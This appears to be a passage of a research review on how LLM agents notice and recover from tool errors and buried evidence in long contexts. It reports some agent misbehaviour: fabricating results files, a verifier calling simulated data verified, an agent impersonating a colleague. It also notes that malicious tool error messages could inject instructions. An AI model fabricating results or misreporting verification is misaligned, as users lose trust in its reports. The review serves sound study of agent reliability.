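In a third study, Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the program that runs a model. The engine had to identify errors from flags and standard phrases. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects faults into tool-use tasks, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one with 32 billion and one with 70 billion. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

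| Fault | Smaller models, C3 off | Smaller models, C3 on | Larger models, C3 off | Larger models, C3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 60.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Transient | 2.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Permanent | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 |

The gain, averaged over the two kinds of fault, was 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. A pass under a permanent fault means that the agent stopped calling tools after it reached the failure, not that it completed the task.

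The engine gave correct guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. The researchers also tried a harness that was given the exact type of every fault. It put its guidance in the tool result, a placement that had generally done worse in the earlier studies, yet it beat the engine by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones. Better information about the fault apparently more than made up for the weaker placement.

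On Kraishan's Loud/Quiet tasks, C3 had no measurable effect, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. Those tasks run over many turns and are scored on the final state of the environment, which one better decision may not change. The engine also classed a missing tool as ambiguous, so it gave no guidance in that case.

C3 may also reduce fabrication. In a small test with Qwen Code (six tasks per model), the agent needed data from a service that refused access, so any results file it wrote had to be made up. With C3 on, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. With C3 off, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a results file in 33%, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50%.

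C3 moves the text of a tool error into the user role, where models are more likely to follow instructions, so a malicious tool could exploit this by putting instructions in its error message. Advising a retry could also lead to a duplicate payment if the first attempt had gone through.

All three studies present the error right after it occurs. The engine adds a note only to the next request after the failure, and later requests contain the failure in its original form. The results therefore show that role and turn order can change a model's reaction to a recent error, but not how it would react to the same error followed by 50,000 tokens of other text.

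### Advice inside the tool result

Guidance in the tool result may have a weak effect only on smaller open models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a chosen call, made that call fail and varied only the wording of the error, which always arrived in the tool result.

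These models often followed advice in the tool result even when it was unhelpful. After a login expired, they recovered in 82% of runs when the error gave only the cause, and in 45% when it also advised running a terminal command. They couldn't run terminal commands, but they had a login tool that would have worked. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%.

In Woo and colleagues' study, rate limits, which block calls that come too quickly, produced a similar pattern to transient errors. The models recovered in 5% of runs when told only that the call had hit a limit, in 59% when given the uninformative message "Operation failed.", and in 88% when instructed to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call. The models evidently processed the rate-limit message and stopped because of it, which supports the view that a model that doesn't retry has not necessarily missed the error.

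Xu and Wu did not vary the role, and Woo and colleagues did not test commercial models, so the two studies do not show whether moving an error into a user turn would help a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Repeating the call that just failed

C3 keeps the failed call in the context, which can be a problem for very small models, since Gumaan found that they tend to copy it. In those tests, the failed call was never the model's most likely output before the failure, but it became the most likely output in 19% of cases afterwards.

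Gumaan measured the change in nats, where an increase of one nat in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Recording the failure raised the log-probability of the whole failed call by 17.38 nats on average, or about one nat per token. Extra copies of the call raised it further. An error message that quoted the failed call, as Python's often do, added 0.71 nats. A second identical failure added 3.33 nats, and with three failures the increase reached 4.03. Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no measurable effect.

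Gumaan also tested position by moving the failed call ahead of the successful steps, so that it was no longer the newest event. This lowered the log-probability of a repeat by only 0.88 nats, so the models were not simply copying the last thing they read. But the tasks needed only two to four short calls, so the failure could have moved back at most about a hundred tokens.

When a half-billion-parameter model acted freely on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated earlier failed calls. Gumaan then blocked the model from writing any call that had already failed. Repeats fell to 8%, but the share of tasks the model solved stayed at 42%.

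Larger models seem to learn more from a recorded failure. Woo and colleagues calculated Gumaan's measure for most of their models as an exploratory check. On average, the record made the failed call less likely, by 0.45 nats per token for the smaller models and 0.52 for the larger ones, but it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases. Gumaan's trend line had put the point where the effect reverses at around 38 billion parameters, though Gumaan warned against relying on it. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't locate that point.

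### Reminders in long sessions

Some harnesses put a warning back at the end of the context when the model seems to need it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, does this. After each round of tool calls, the harness checks for eight conditions, including a failed call the agent has not retried and a run of five or more file reads. If it finds one, it adds a short user message just before the next model call. For example, after a failed edit it can tell the agent that the file has changed and to read it again.

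Bui introduced the reminders because agents stopped following their standing instructions in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls. An agent told to run the tests after every edit did so at first and later stopped. Another gave up after a failed edit, although its instructions were to reread the file and retry. Reminders for six specific types of error worked better than a general request to try again. Some early reminders appeared on every turn, and the agent began to loop on the reminder itself, so OpenDev now limits how often each type appears, with a maximum of three times for reminders about errors.

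Bui reports that in early experiments, agents complied noticeably less with reminders in the system role than with reminders in the user role. This is an engineer's observation, with no figures or controlled test described. Bui's account is also inconsistent, because its section on recovering from tool errors describes the messages as system messages. In Woo and colleagues' tests, the note failed to stop Llama-3.1-8B in either role when the failed call was missing, so the better role may depend on the model and the surrounding history.

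A reminder of this kind places the warning just before the decision, but only for problems the harness can detect. A silent fault, such as the export cut off at row 200, would not trigger one. Bui's observations also don't show that distance caused the original lapses. After 15 tool calls, the agent's instructions were further back in the context, but the agent was also later in the task, with more unfinished work and more earlier failures.

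## Errors that are in the history but are not acted on

When researchers read failed agent runs in full, they usually find text in the context that contradicted the agent's mistake. Some of that text may have been too far back for the agent to use. But distance can't explain the failures in which agents misread recent signals, or notice a problem and don't know how to fix it.

### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

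Wang and colleagues studied multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles work on a task by passing messages to each other. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs on question-answering tasks. The rest came from a set of 19 human-labelled runs in another collection, MAD. The researchers left out seven runs longer than 200,000 characters, roughly 50,000 tokens. They labelled the others in batches balanced by length until their budget ran out, after 96 runs. One of the 96 had a correct final answer, which left 95 failures.

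A separate Claude instance labelled each run, reading it from start to finish and filling in a form with 38 fields. The fields included the earliest fault that led to the failure, any text that contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the failure showed, and what the agents did with that text.

| Contradicting evidence before the failure showed | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
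| An agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged | 19 |
| It was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| Not in any of these groups | 1 |

Of the 95 runs, 68 contained evidence against the mistake. In one of the runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Any effect of position should appear mainly in the 41 runs where nobody mentioned the evidence (43% of the failures). Many of the runs were probably too short for the evidence to end up far back in the context. The published percentages imply that about 38 of the 68 runs with evidence came from one system, CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median of nine steps. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already present when the fault occurred. The typical fault came 18% of the way through a run, when the context was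 still fairly short. But a single message can be long, and the researchers did not measure how much text separated the evidence from the decision it should have changed.

A run from another collection illustrates the method. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two tool results showed what had gone wrong, but the agent never reacted to either, even when they were new. Each turn of waiting pushed earlier results further back in the context, which may have made them harder to use.

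A sample of failed runs overstates how badly agents use evidence, because an agent that spots and fixes its mistake usually finishes the task, so its run is left out of the sample. The same bias affects the results on repairs. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and an agent expressed doubt in 14 more. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or data, and four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents fell back into the same loop.

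Some agents also lost the chance to use the evidence. In 25 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the lead agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Wang and colleagues did not have humans check the evidence labels. For 88 runs they could compare the step where the fault began with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 52. That comparison does not test whether contradicting evidence existed. Claude was also labelling runs that had failed, and a reader who knows a run failed can spot a contradiction more easily than the agents could.

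### A silent error at step 2 that surfaced at step 23

Zhao and colleagues have firmer labels for their 1,184 failed coding runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed every failed run independently and settled any disagreements. They marked three steps in each run. The error time, $t_{\text{err}}$, is the step of the decisive error. The lock-in time, $t_{\text{lock}}$, is the step after which the run never got back on track. The third, $t_{\text{obs}}$, is the step at which the first visible sign of trouble appeared. Two intervals follow:

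$$\text{fix window} = t_{\text{lock}} - t_{\text{err}} \qquad\qquad \text{observability lag} = t_{\text{obs}} - t_{\text{lock}}$$

The run in which an agent built a website in the wrong folder has these times:

| Step | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The command to enter the project folder failed and printed nothing | $t_{\text{err}}$ |
| 6 | The agent ran Git commands to set up a branch, which also printed nothing, and began building the site | $t_{\text{lock}}$ |
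| 7–22 | The agent wrote every page in the wrong folder, with no error | |
| 23 | Git reported that the folder was not a repository | $t_{\text{obs}}$ |

The fix window was 4 steps and the observability lag was 17 steps. The only hints before step 23 were two empty results, so the agent's failure to notice anything wrong between steps 7 and 22 is weak evidence about its attention to old text.

Across all failed runs, the median lock-in came at about step 12, five steps after the median error and about four before the median first sign. The typical run lasted 27 steps. The median fix window, from error to lock-in, was only one step. This is shorter than the five-step gap because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. The window was at least three steps in 43.9% of runs and more than ten in 239 runs, about a fifth.

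Lock-in describes what an agent did, so a repair may still have been possible. The website agent could have checked its folder at step 7, and at step 23 it could presumably still have moved the finished pages. The label also depends on hindsight, since a run that recovered late would have a later lock-in or none.

In the study, visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. The gap suggests that using a signal matters more than receiving one. But in the typical failed run, the first signal came after recovery had become impossible, so many of these agents may have had nothing to respond to in time. Tasks that an agent finds easy may also produce errors that are easier to fix, which could explain part of the gap.

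Zhao and colleagues then tested whether an outside reader could spot the trouble earlier. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed the lock-in point, repeating this for 2,659 excerpts from 600 runs. When the model said yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The model had been told to look for trouble, so a lack of prompting probably doesn't explain its misses. Often the text showed nothing wrong unless the reader compared it with the requirements.

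### Ignored errors, ignored warnings and partly read output

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a sound approach but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
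| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Only the 4.1% who continued despite contrary evidence appear to have passed over a signal. Distance may also explain forgotten requirements, because the task description stays near the start of the context while the history grows. But if the agent added 600 tokens a turn, the description would be only about 4,000 tokens back at the median error step.

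An agent can read an error message and still base an unverified assumption on it. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", meaning that the program wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and created it in another location. The message was short, explicit and the latest text in the context, and the agent changed its plan because of it, but it misinterpreted the message.

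*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study whose categories match overlooked signals more closely. The researchers collected 2,518 runs, most of them on terminal tasks and the rest on software repair and data analysis in biology. People marked the first mistake in each run. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs, using a list of 88 categories fixed in advance.

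Three of the categories are proceeding despite an explicit error message, overlooking a softer warning, and acting on output that the agent had read only in part. They belong to a family of nine perception errors, which together made up 102 of the 6,967 mistakes (1.5%). Another category describes burial almost exactly. It covers cases where the agent did not retrieve relevant information from its context when it needed it. The model assigned no mistakes to this category.

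That zero is weak evidence against burial, because a second model that repeated the sorting often disagreed with the first on individual categories. Their agreement score was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though it rose to 0.66 for whole families of errors. Either model could have classified a buried signal as a failure to use information from earlier in the run, which counts as a reasoning error, or as a loss of earlier context, which counts as a memory error. Reasoning errors made up 10.8% of mistakes and memory errors 1.2%.

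These lower rates aren't directly comparable with the 68 of 95 runs in which Wang and colleagues found contradicting evidence, because the studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues looked for contradicting text anywhere before the failure. The other two studies classified the mistake itself, so acting on a false belief could count as a false assumption even if an earlier result had disproved the belief. Rahman and colleagues also counted only decisions that changed something, so overlooking a warning did not count as a mistake until the agent took a wrong action.

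### Recovery after the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues identified a first mistake in 1,122 runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that something had gone wrong. When agents noticed a mistake, they had usually just received an error message. Without such a message, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

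Noticing made almost no difference to recovery within either of the two main kinds of task.

| Runs with a first mistake | Solved after the agent noticed | Solved when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
| Terminal tasks | 18% | 16% |

In software repair, tests show an agent whether its fix worked, so it can keep changing the code until they pass without recognising which earlier step was wrong. Agents on terminal tasks noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback to guide a repair. Pooling the two kinds of task would make noticing mistakes look harmful, because agents recovered less often on the tasks where they noticed more.

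Mistakes also led to more mistakes. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Later parts of a run therefore contain more errors for reasons unrelated to context length.

The researchers call their findings on recovery and noticing directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The recovery figures also leave out 588 failed runs in which the annotators could find no single mistake that started the failure. As in Kraishan's trials, the language-model judge would miss a problem that the agent noticed but didn't write about.

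### Loud and silent faults in controlled trials

Readers can't tell from recorded runs alone whether an agent failed because it didn't notice an error or because its task was hard. To address this, Kraishan used software between the agent and its tools to make one call go wrong in each trial. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as a file system, a trading service or a travel-booking site.

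The three loud faults were a timeout, an unavailable tool, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The silent fault was a wrong value in a normal-looking result. The software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. In 226 of the 1,920 trials the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. That left 1,694 trials to analyse, 384 of them fault-free by design.

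| Fault | Trials | Agent noticed a problem | Run ended in the fault-free state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Unavailable tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The 26.8% in the first row is the false-alarm rate, from the 306 fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably luck. Suppose agents detect a fraction $d$ of wrong values, and report a problem in the rest at the false-alarm rate $b$. The observed rate is then $p = d + (1-d)b$, which gives

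$$d = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

With $p = 0.588$ and $b = 0.268$, $d$ is about 0.44. For the loud faults together, $p$ was 0.913, so $d$ is about 0.88. This is a rough correction that Kraishan doesn't make, but it suggests that agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

Distance had little to do with these misses. The median fault came at step 3, and an agent counted as noticing a fault only if the text it wrote next showed it, so agents were overlooking wrong values at the very end of short contexts. A written instruction to check the result of every call didn't help either. Kraishan tested it with two Claude models, and the noticing rate rose by 0.6 points for one and 2.5 for the other, both within chance.

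The table also shows that noticing a fault and recovering from it were only loosely connected. Agents noticed over 90% of the unavailable tools but recovered least often from that fault, since no retry could bring the tool back. Across all faults, runs ended in the fault-free state 55.6% of the time when the agent had noticed a problem and 55.7% when it had not. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had noticed. Once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3 and could be due to chance.

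The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and its more direct instruct counterpart. The table breaks down Kraishan's overall differences by family, giving the reasoning model's result minus the instruct model's in percentage points.

| Family | Noticing | Changing the next action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek (R1 and V3) | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
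| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |

The differences point the same way in all three families, but only Qwen's differences in noticing and in changing the next action are reliable on their own. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a result. Alternatively, reasoning models may notice errors just as often but change course without mentioning them. The judge would count such cases as misses, which would produce the same pattern.

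### Telling the agent where its mistake is

If agents fail because they can't find an error in their history, pointing to it should help. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with errors that agents had made themselves. Ten open models attempted tasks in three simulated environments, and the researchers saved 129 checkpoints, each with the history and the state of the environment right after an error. Other models then continued from these checkpoints. Most of the errors were silent. For example, an agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line got a message that the change had succeeded.

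Twelve models resumed from these checkpoints with four levels of help, although the two commercial models were not run in one environment. At the first level, a model received only the history. The second added the sentence "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." The third also identified the wrong tool call. The fourth described what the call had changed, gave a tested way to undo it where one existed, and explained when to involve the user. The table shows how many runs ended with the error corrected. τ²-bench is a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated user, and AppWorld involves personal apps such as payment services.

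| Help | τ²-bench (455 runs) | BFCL (444 runs) | AppWorld (538 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Notice that an error occurred | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Location of the error | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Repair guidance | 54 | 72 | 25 |

The researchers showed that 57 checkpoints had a fix and proved that 15 had none, but could not determine whether the remaining 57 had one. Among the BFCL checkpoints with a known fix, repair guidance raised corrections from 10 to 70 of 228 runs, while the notice and the location again changed almost nothing. So for most of these models, finding the error was not the main obstacle.

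The experiment can't show whether models lacked the diagnosis or the remedy, because repair guidance includes both an explanation of the error and a way to undo it. Carrying out the repair was also part of the difficulty. In a separate test on 18 BFCL checkpoints, supplying the exact calls raised corrections by 14.4 points over guidance.

GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model in the test, was an exception in τ²-bench. It corrected 9 of 38 errors unaided, 11 with the notice, 14 with the location and 16 with guidance. The other eleven models corrected none without guidance, so the small rise in the table's first column came entirely from GPT-6.1-sol. Repeated runs on the checkpoints with known fixes gave the same order. Finding the error seems to matter for a model that can repair errors it knows about. But in BFCL, the notice and location didn't help GPT-6.1-sol. Based on its published totals,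 it corrected 7 of 37 errors unaided, 5 with the notice, 6 with the location and 16 with guidance.

Some models reported the error but did not correct it. With guidance, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the mistake in 61% of its τ²-bench runs and corrected none. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test still contained the original error, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. In 13 of the 84 BFCL runs where an agent with guidance corrected the error, the agent later undid the correction.

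The study has several limits. The researchers individually reviewed only 27 of the 129 checkpoints and relied on automatic screening for the rest. In the main comparison, each model ran only once per checkpoint at each level of help. Several models ran with little or no reasoning before each answer, which may have made it harder for them to diagnose an error from its location alone.

Every run also resumed immediately after the error, so the distance to the model's next decision was close to zero. Neither Dokme and colleagues nor the other studies of unused evidence varied this distance. Wang, Zhao and Rahman, each with colleagues, used runs as they had happened, and Kraishan assessed right after the fault whether the agent had noticed it. With the error next to the decision and its location given, the twelve models corrected it in only 33 of 1,437 runs. Moving such an error 50,000 tokens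 further back could hardly lower a rate of 2%, so a test of distance, like those in the next section, needs errors that agents usually repair at short distances.

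## Separating depth in the context from step in the task

An agent that encounters a fault at step 30 of a task has a longer history to read than one that encounters it at step 5. It has also finished more of the work, has fewer steps left before its limit, and has had more time to make mistakes of its own. Any of these differences could change how well it handles the fault, so a lower recovery rate for late faults wouldn't show that the longer context was the cause.

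If a tester scores every run at the same point and each step adds $g$ tokens, a fault one step earlier in the task is always $g$ tokens further from that point, so the effects of step and distance are confounded. Scoring the agent's next action after each fault instead keeps the distance close to zero, so it can't show an effect of distance. To separate the effects, a tester has to change the text without changing the task, or the reverse. Researchers tried parts of this in four studies from 2026.

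### Steps against tokens

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether agents fail on longer tasks because they take more steps or because they read more text. The study used nine models, most of them now old. Six were open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three were commercial systems, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of the four kinds of task, the model followed a sequence of 2 to 32 operations, such as updating account balances, tracking a variable through reassignments or editing a string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Programs checked the answers in all 10,664 runs.

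Success fell as tasks got longer, which would happen even if models read long contexts perfectly. An agent that gets each step right with probability $r$ gets all $H$ steps right with probability $r^H$. At $r = 0.95$, its chance of success is 90% for two steps and 19% for 32. A curve of this shape fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

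To separate steps from text, Mittal presented the same operations from the first three kinds of task in three ways.

| Condition | How the operations arrived | What the model could read | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn | The full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One per turn | Recent turns and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All in one turn | All the operations | −0.40 |

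The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are their logarithm. A slope of −0.44 means that each doubling of the number of operations multiplies the odds by about 0.64, while a slope of −0.69 halves them. Going from 2 to 32 operations takes four doublings. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at 2 operations would succeed at 32 about 61% of the time on the natural slope, 36% on the compressed slope and 65% on the padded slope. The difference between the natural and compressed slopes is too large to be chance, but the difference between natural and padded is not.

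Mittal concluded that step count causes the decline and context length does not. The first part is plausible, but the experiment can't establish the second because no condition lengthened the context while keeping the number of steps the same. The compressed condition shortened the context by removing the model's earlier work. A model tracking account balances may need that work, and Mittal acknowledges that the model loses the "scaffold of its own prior reasoning". The steeper slope shows that losing working notes hurts performance, much as coding agents did badly when the harness deleted tool output before they had read it.

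The padded condition put all the operations into one prompt and, despite its name, added no filler. This probably made the context shorter, since the model no longer wrote a reply after each operation. The contexts were probably short anyway, since 32 brief operations may come to only a few thousand tokens. The similar slopes suggest that splitting a task into turns does not cause success to fall with length. A test of context length would keep the turns and the working notes and add irrelevant text.

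Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and took this as a sign that the risk of error rises during a run. But these agents rarely recovered once they made an error, which would by itself lower accuracy at later steps even if those steps were no harder. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered, it would still be on track 77% of the time after five steps but only 28% after 25.

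### The same request with more data

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) keeps the user's request the same and enlarges the data that the agent has to search. In one task, the agent collects final-exam dates from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. A program can add courses, irrelevant announcements and special cases, such as courses without an exam. The benchmark has 15 such tasks at seven sizes, with five random versions of each, so the score at each size comes from 75 runs. Size is the number of tokens in all the tool output that an agent would need to read. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded at five of the sizes.

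| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Developers have since released successors to these models, but the drop is striking. The request never changed, but more courses mean more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the run. An agent that got each entry right 99% of the time would complete a list of 10 correctly in 90% of runs and a list of 70 in only 49%, even if context length had no effect.

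The number of steps wasn't constant either. For most models, tool calls and the length of the run rose with the size of the data up to about 96,000 tokens, then levelled off while the data kept growing, because agents were stopping early. In one run, an agent looking for products that met certain criteria fetched the first 100 of the shop's more than 200 products, found no match and ended the task. The evidence it missed was never in its context, so position can't explain the failure.

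Some models also lost text they had already read, because the harness kept only the most recent part of any history that exceeded the model's context window. The window was 130,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 200,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models called tools more often than the others, partly to recover the dropped text.

One type of failure is closer to an overlooked signal. In one example, an agent read that a machine's vibration was 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Zeng and colleagues observed that such distortions became more common in long contexts, but the example doesn't show how far back in the context the correct value was.

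The researchers also tried reducing the text. At 128,000 tokens, they let agents write programs that called the tools and returned only a final result. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 10.7% to 24.0%, and its average run shrank from 191,000 tokens to 103,000. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, but with 75 runs that difference could be chance. The programs also replaced many separate decisions with one piece of code that can work through every page of results, so this change, too, altered both the steps and the length.

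### Moving the evidence to the end

A cleaner test of position changes only where the evidence is. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) came close to this in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, using saved decision points at which a model had to choose the next action from a list. They tested 17 fast systems, most of them built to score the options in one pass without writing out reasoning, and compared them with the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol.

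One experiment used 1,200 generated decisions. Each gave the model a goal, four rules in order of priority, a default action, a record of past steps and nine possible actions. The record established eight facts. Four determined which rule applied, and the other four were distractions, each linked to a tempting wrong action. The correct action was always the one given by the first rule whose condition held. The table shows how often JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, chose correctly. Some figures were calculated by adding the reported gains to its original score.

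| What JEV received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The original record | 79.1% |
| The record with neutral wording | 79.6% |
| The record without the distracting facts | 86.9% |
| The decisive evidence moved to the end, in the order of the rules | 87.0% |
| The decisive evidence moved to the end, in reverse order | 89.9% |
| The original record plus a summary of the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
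| The original record plus a summary of the four relevant facts | 97.4% |
| Only the facts | 100.0% |

The step, the rules and the facts stayed the same when the evidence moved, so the gain of 7.9 points, or 10.8 in reverse order, came from the arrangement of the text. But the move also brought scattered pieces of evidence together, and older models did better when the passages they needed were adjacent. So some of the gain may come from grouping the evidence rather than moving it closer to the decision.

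When the researchers asked JEV about each relevant fact in a separate request, leaving the evidence in its original place, it answered almost perfectly. In most of its wrong choices, it skipped a rule that applied in favour of a later one, or followed one of the distractions. Moving the evidence helped the model use facts it could already find.

Other systems behaved differently. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the original record, so moving the evidence could hardly help it. Clef, a Cloudflare model, gained 33 points when the distractions were removed. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 92.8% of cases. Most of its errors came from misreading facts, and it misread facts that later steps had overwritten about as often as facts that had stayed the same.

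In a second test, Li and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and varied the number of irrelevant steps between a decisive observation and the decision. From 0 to 15 steps, no competent system lost more than three points. Gemma stayed between 92% and 94%, and JEV between 84% and 90%. But observations in this game are only a sentence or two long, so 15 steps probably come to less than a thousand tokens, or fewer than two turns of a typical coding agent.

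Longer histories did lower accuracy when the agent still had to search for an object. After more than seven steps, JEV's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, and Clef's from 91% to 55%. When the agent had already seen the object, Clef's accuracy stayed within about ten points of its level on short histories for up to 23 steps. To search well, an agent has to remember every place it has looked, while an agent that has seen the object needs only one observation. Combining many old observations seems to make this game harder than how far back any one of them is.

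These tests each end after a single choice, so they measure whether an agent picks the right next action but not whether it would recover over later steps.

### Early and late errors on a phone

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate Android phones. They found the first error in each recorded run and restored the phone and the history to a point just before or just after it. Other models then continued from there. The main comparison used 312 cases from 104 tasks and 18 models.

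The researchers compared two remedies. Rewinding undoes the error, and its value is how much more often the agent succeeds from just before the error than from just after it. Injection leaves the error in place and adds one further action for the agent. Its value is how much more often the agent succeeds when that action comes from an attempt that later succeeded than when it comes from one that later failed. The table gives both gains in percentage points.

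| Steps before the error | Cases | Gain from rewinding | Gain from injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 | +7.55 |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 | +5.86 |

Undoing an error helped most when it came early, while a good next action helped only from the fourth step on. Lim and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leaves little context behind, so trying again takes little effort, whereas an agent with a long history needs the specific action that lets it recover.

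In each case, the models started from the same phone state and history, but the researchers did not choose when the errors happened. Late errors came from agents that had got further, so the tasks and the types of mistake may have differed too. To check whether late errors came from longer tasks, the researchers split the runs into thirds by total length. The pattern appeared in each third, so task length is an unlikely explanation. This check doesn't separate step from context length, because even in runs of equal length, an error at step 9 has more text before it than an error at step 3.

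The models also always resumed straight after the error, so the distance was always close to zero. The gain from rewinding measures how much harm the error did, and it was more than twice as large for the earliest errors as for the latest. The timing of an error can therefore change that harm by several points even when the distance stays the same. In a test that doesn't separate timing from distance, this could be mistaken for an effect of position.

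Here is what each comparison kept the same and what it changed.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed on purpose | Also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening the history | Operations and turns | Length of the context | Access to earlier work |
| Putting all operations in one prompt | Operations | Number of turns | The model's own replies in the context |
| Enlarging the data | The user's request | Text the agent must read | Items to get right, tool calls, sometimes lost history |
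| Moving evidence to the end | Task, step and facts | Position of the evidence | How close together the evidence is |
| Adding steps after the evidence | The decisive observation | Number of steps in between | Probably total length |
| Comparing early and late phone errors | Distance from the error | Nothing, since errors fell where they fell | Step, length, finished work, type of error |

### Crossing the step with the distance

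A tester can tell the effects apart by combining every fault step with every distance. The test needs a signal that agents usually act on when it is close, since otherwise their performance has no room to fall. The signal should also not require immediate action, because agents tend to deal with an ordinary error message at once, which leaves nothing to decide later.

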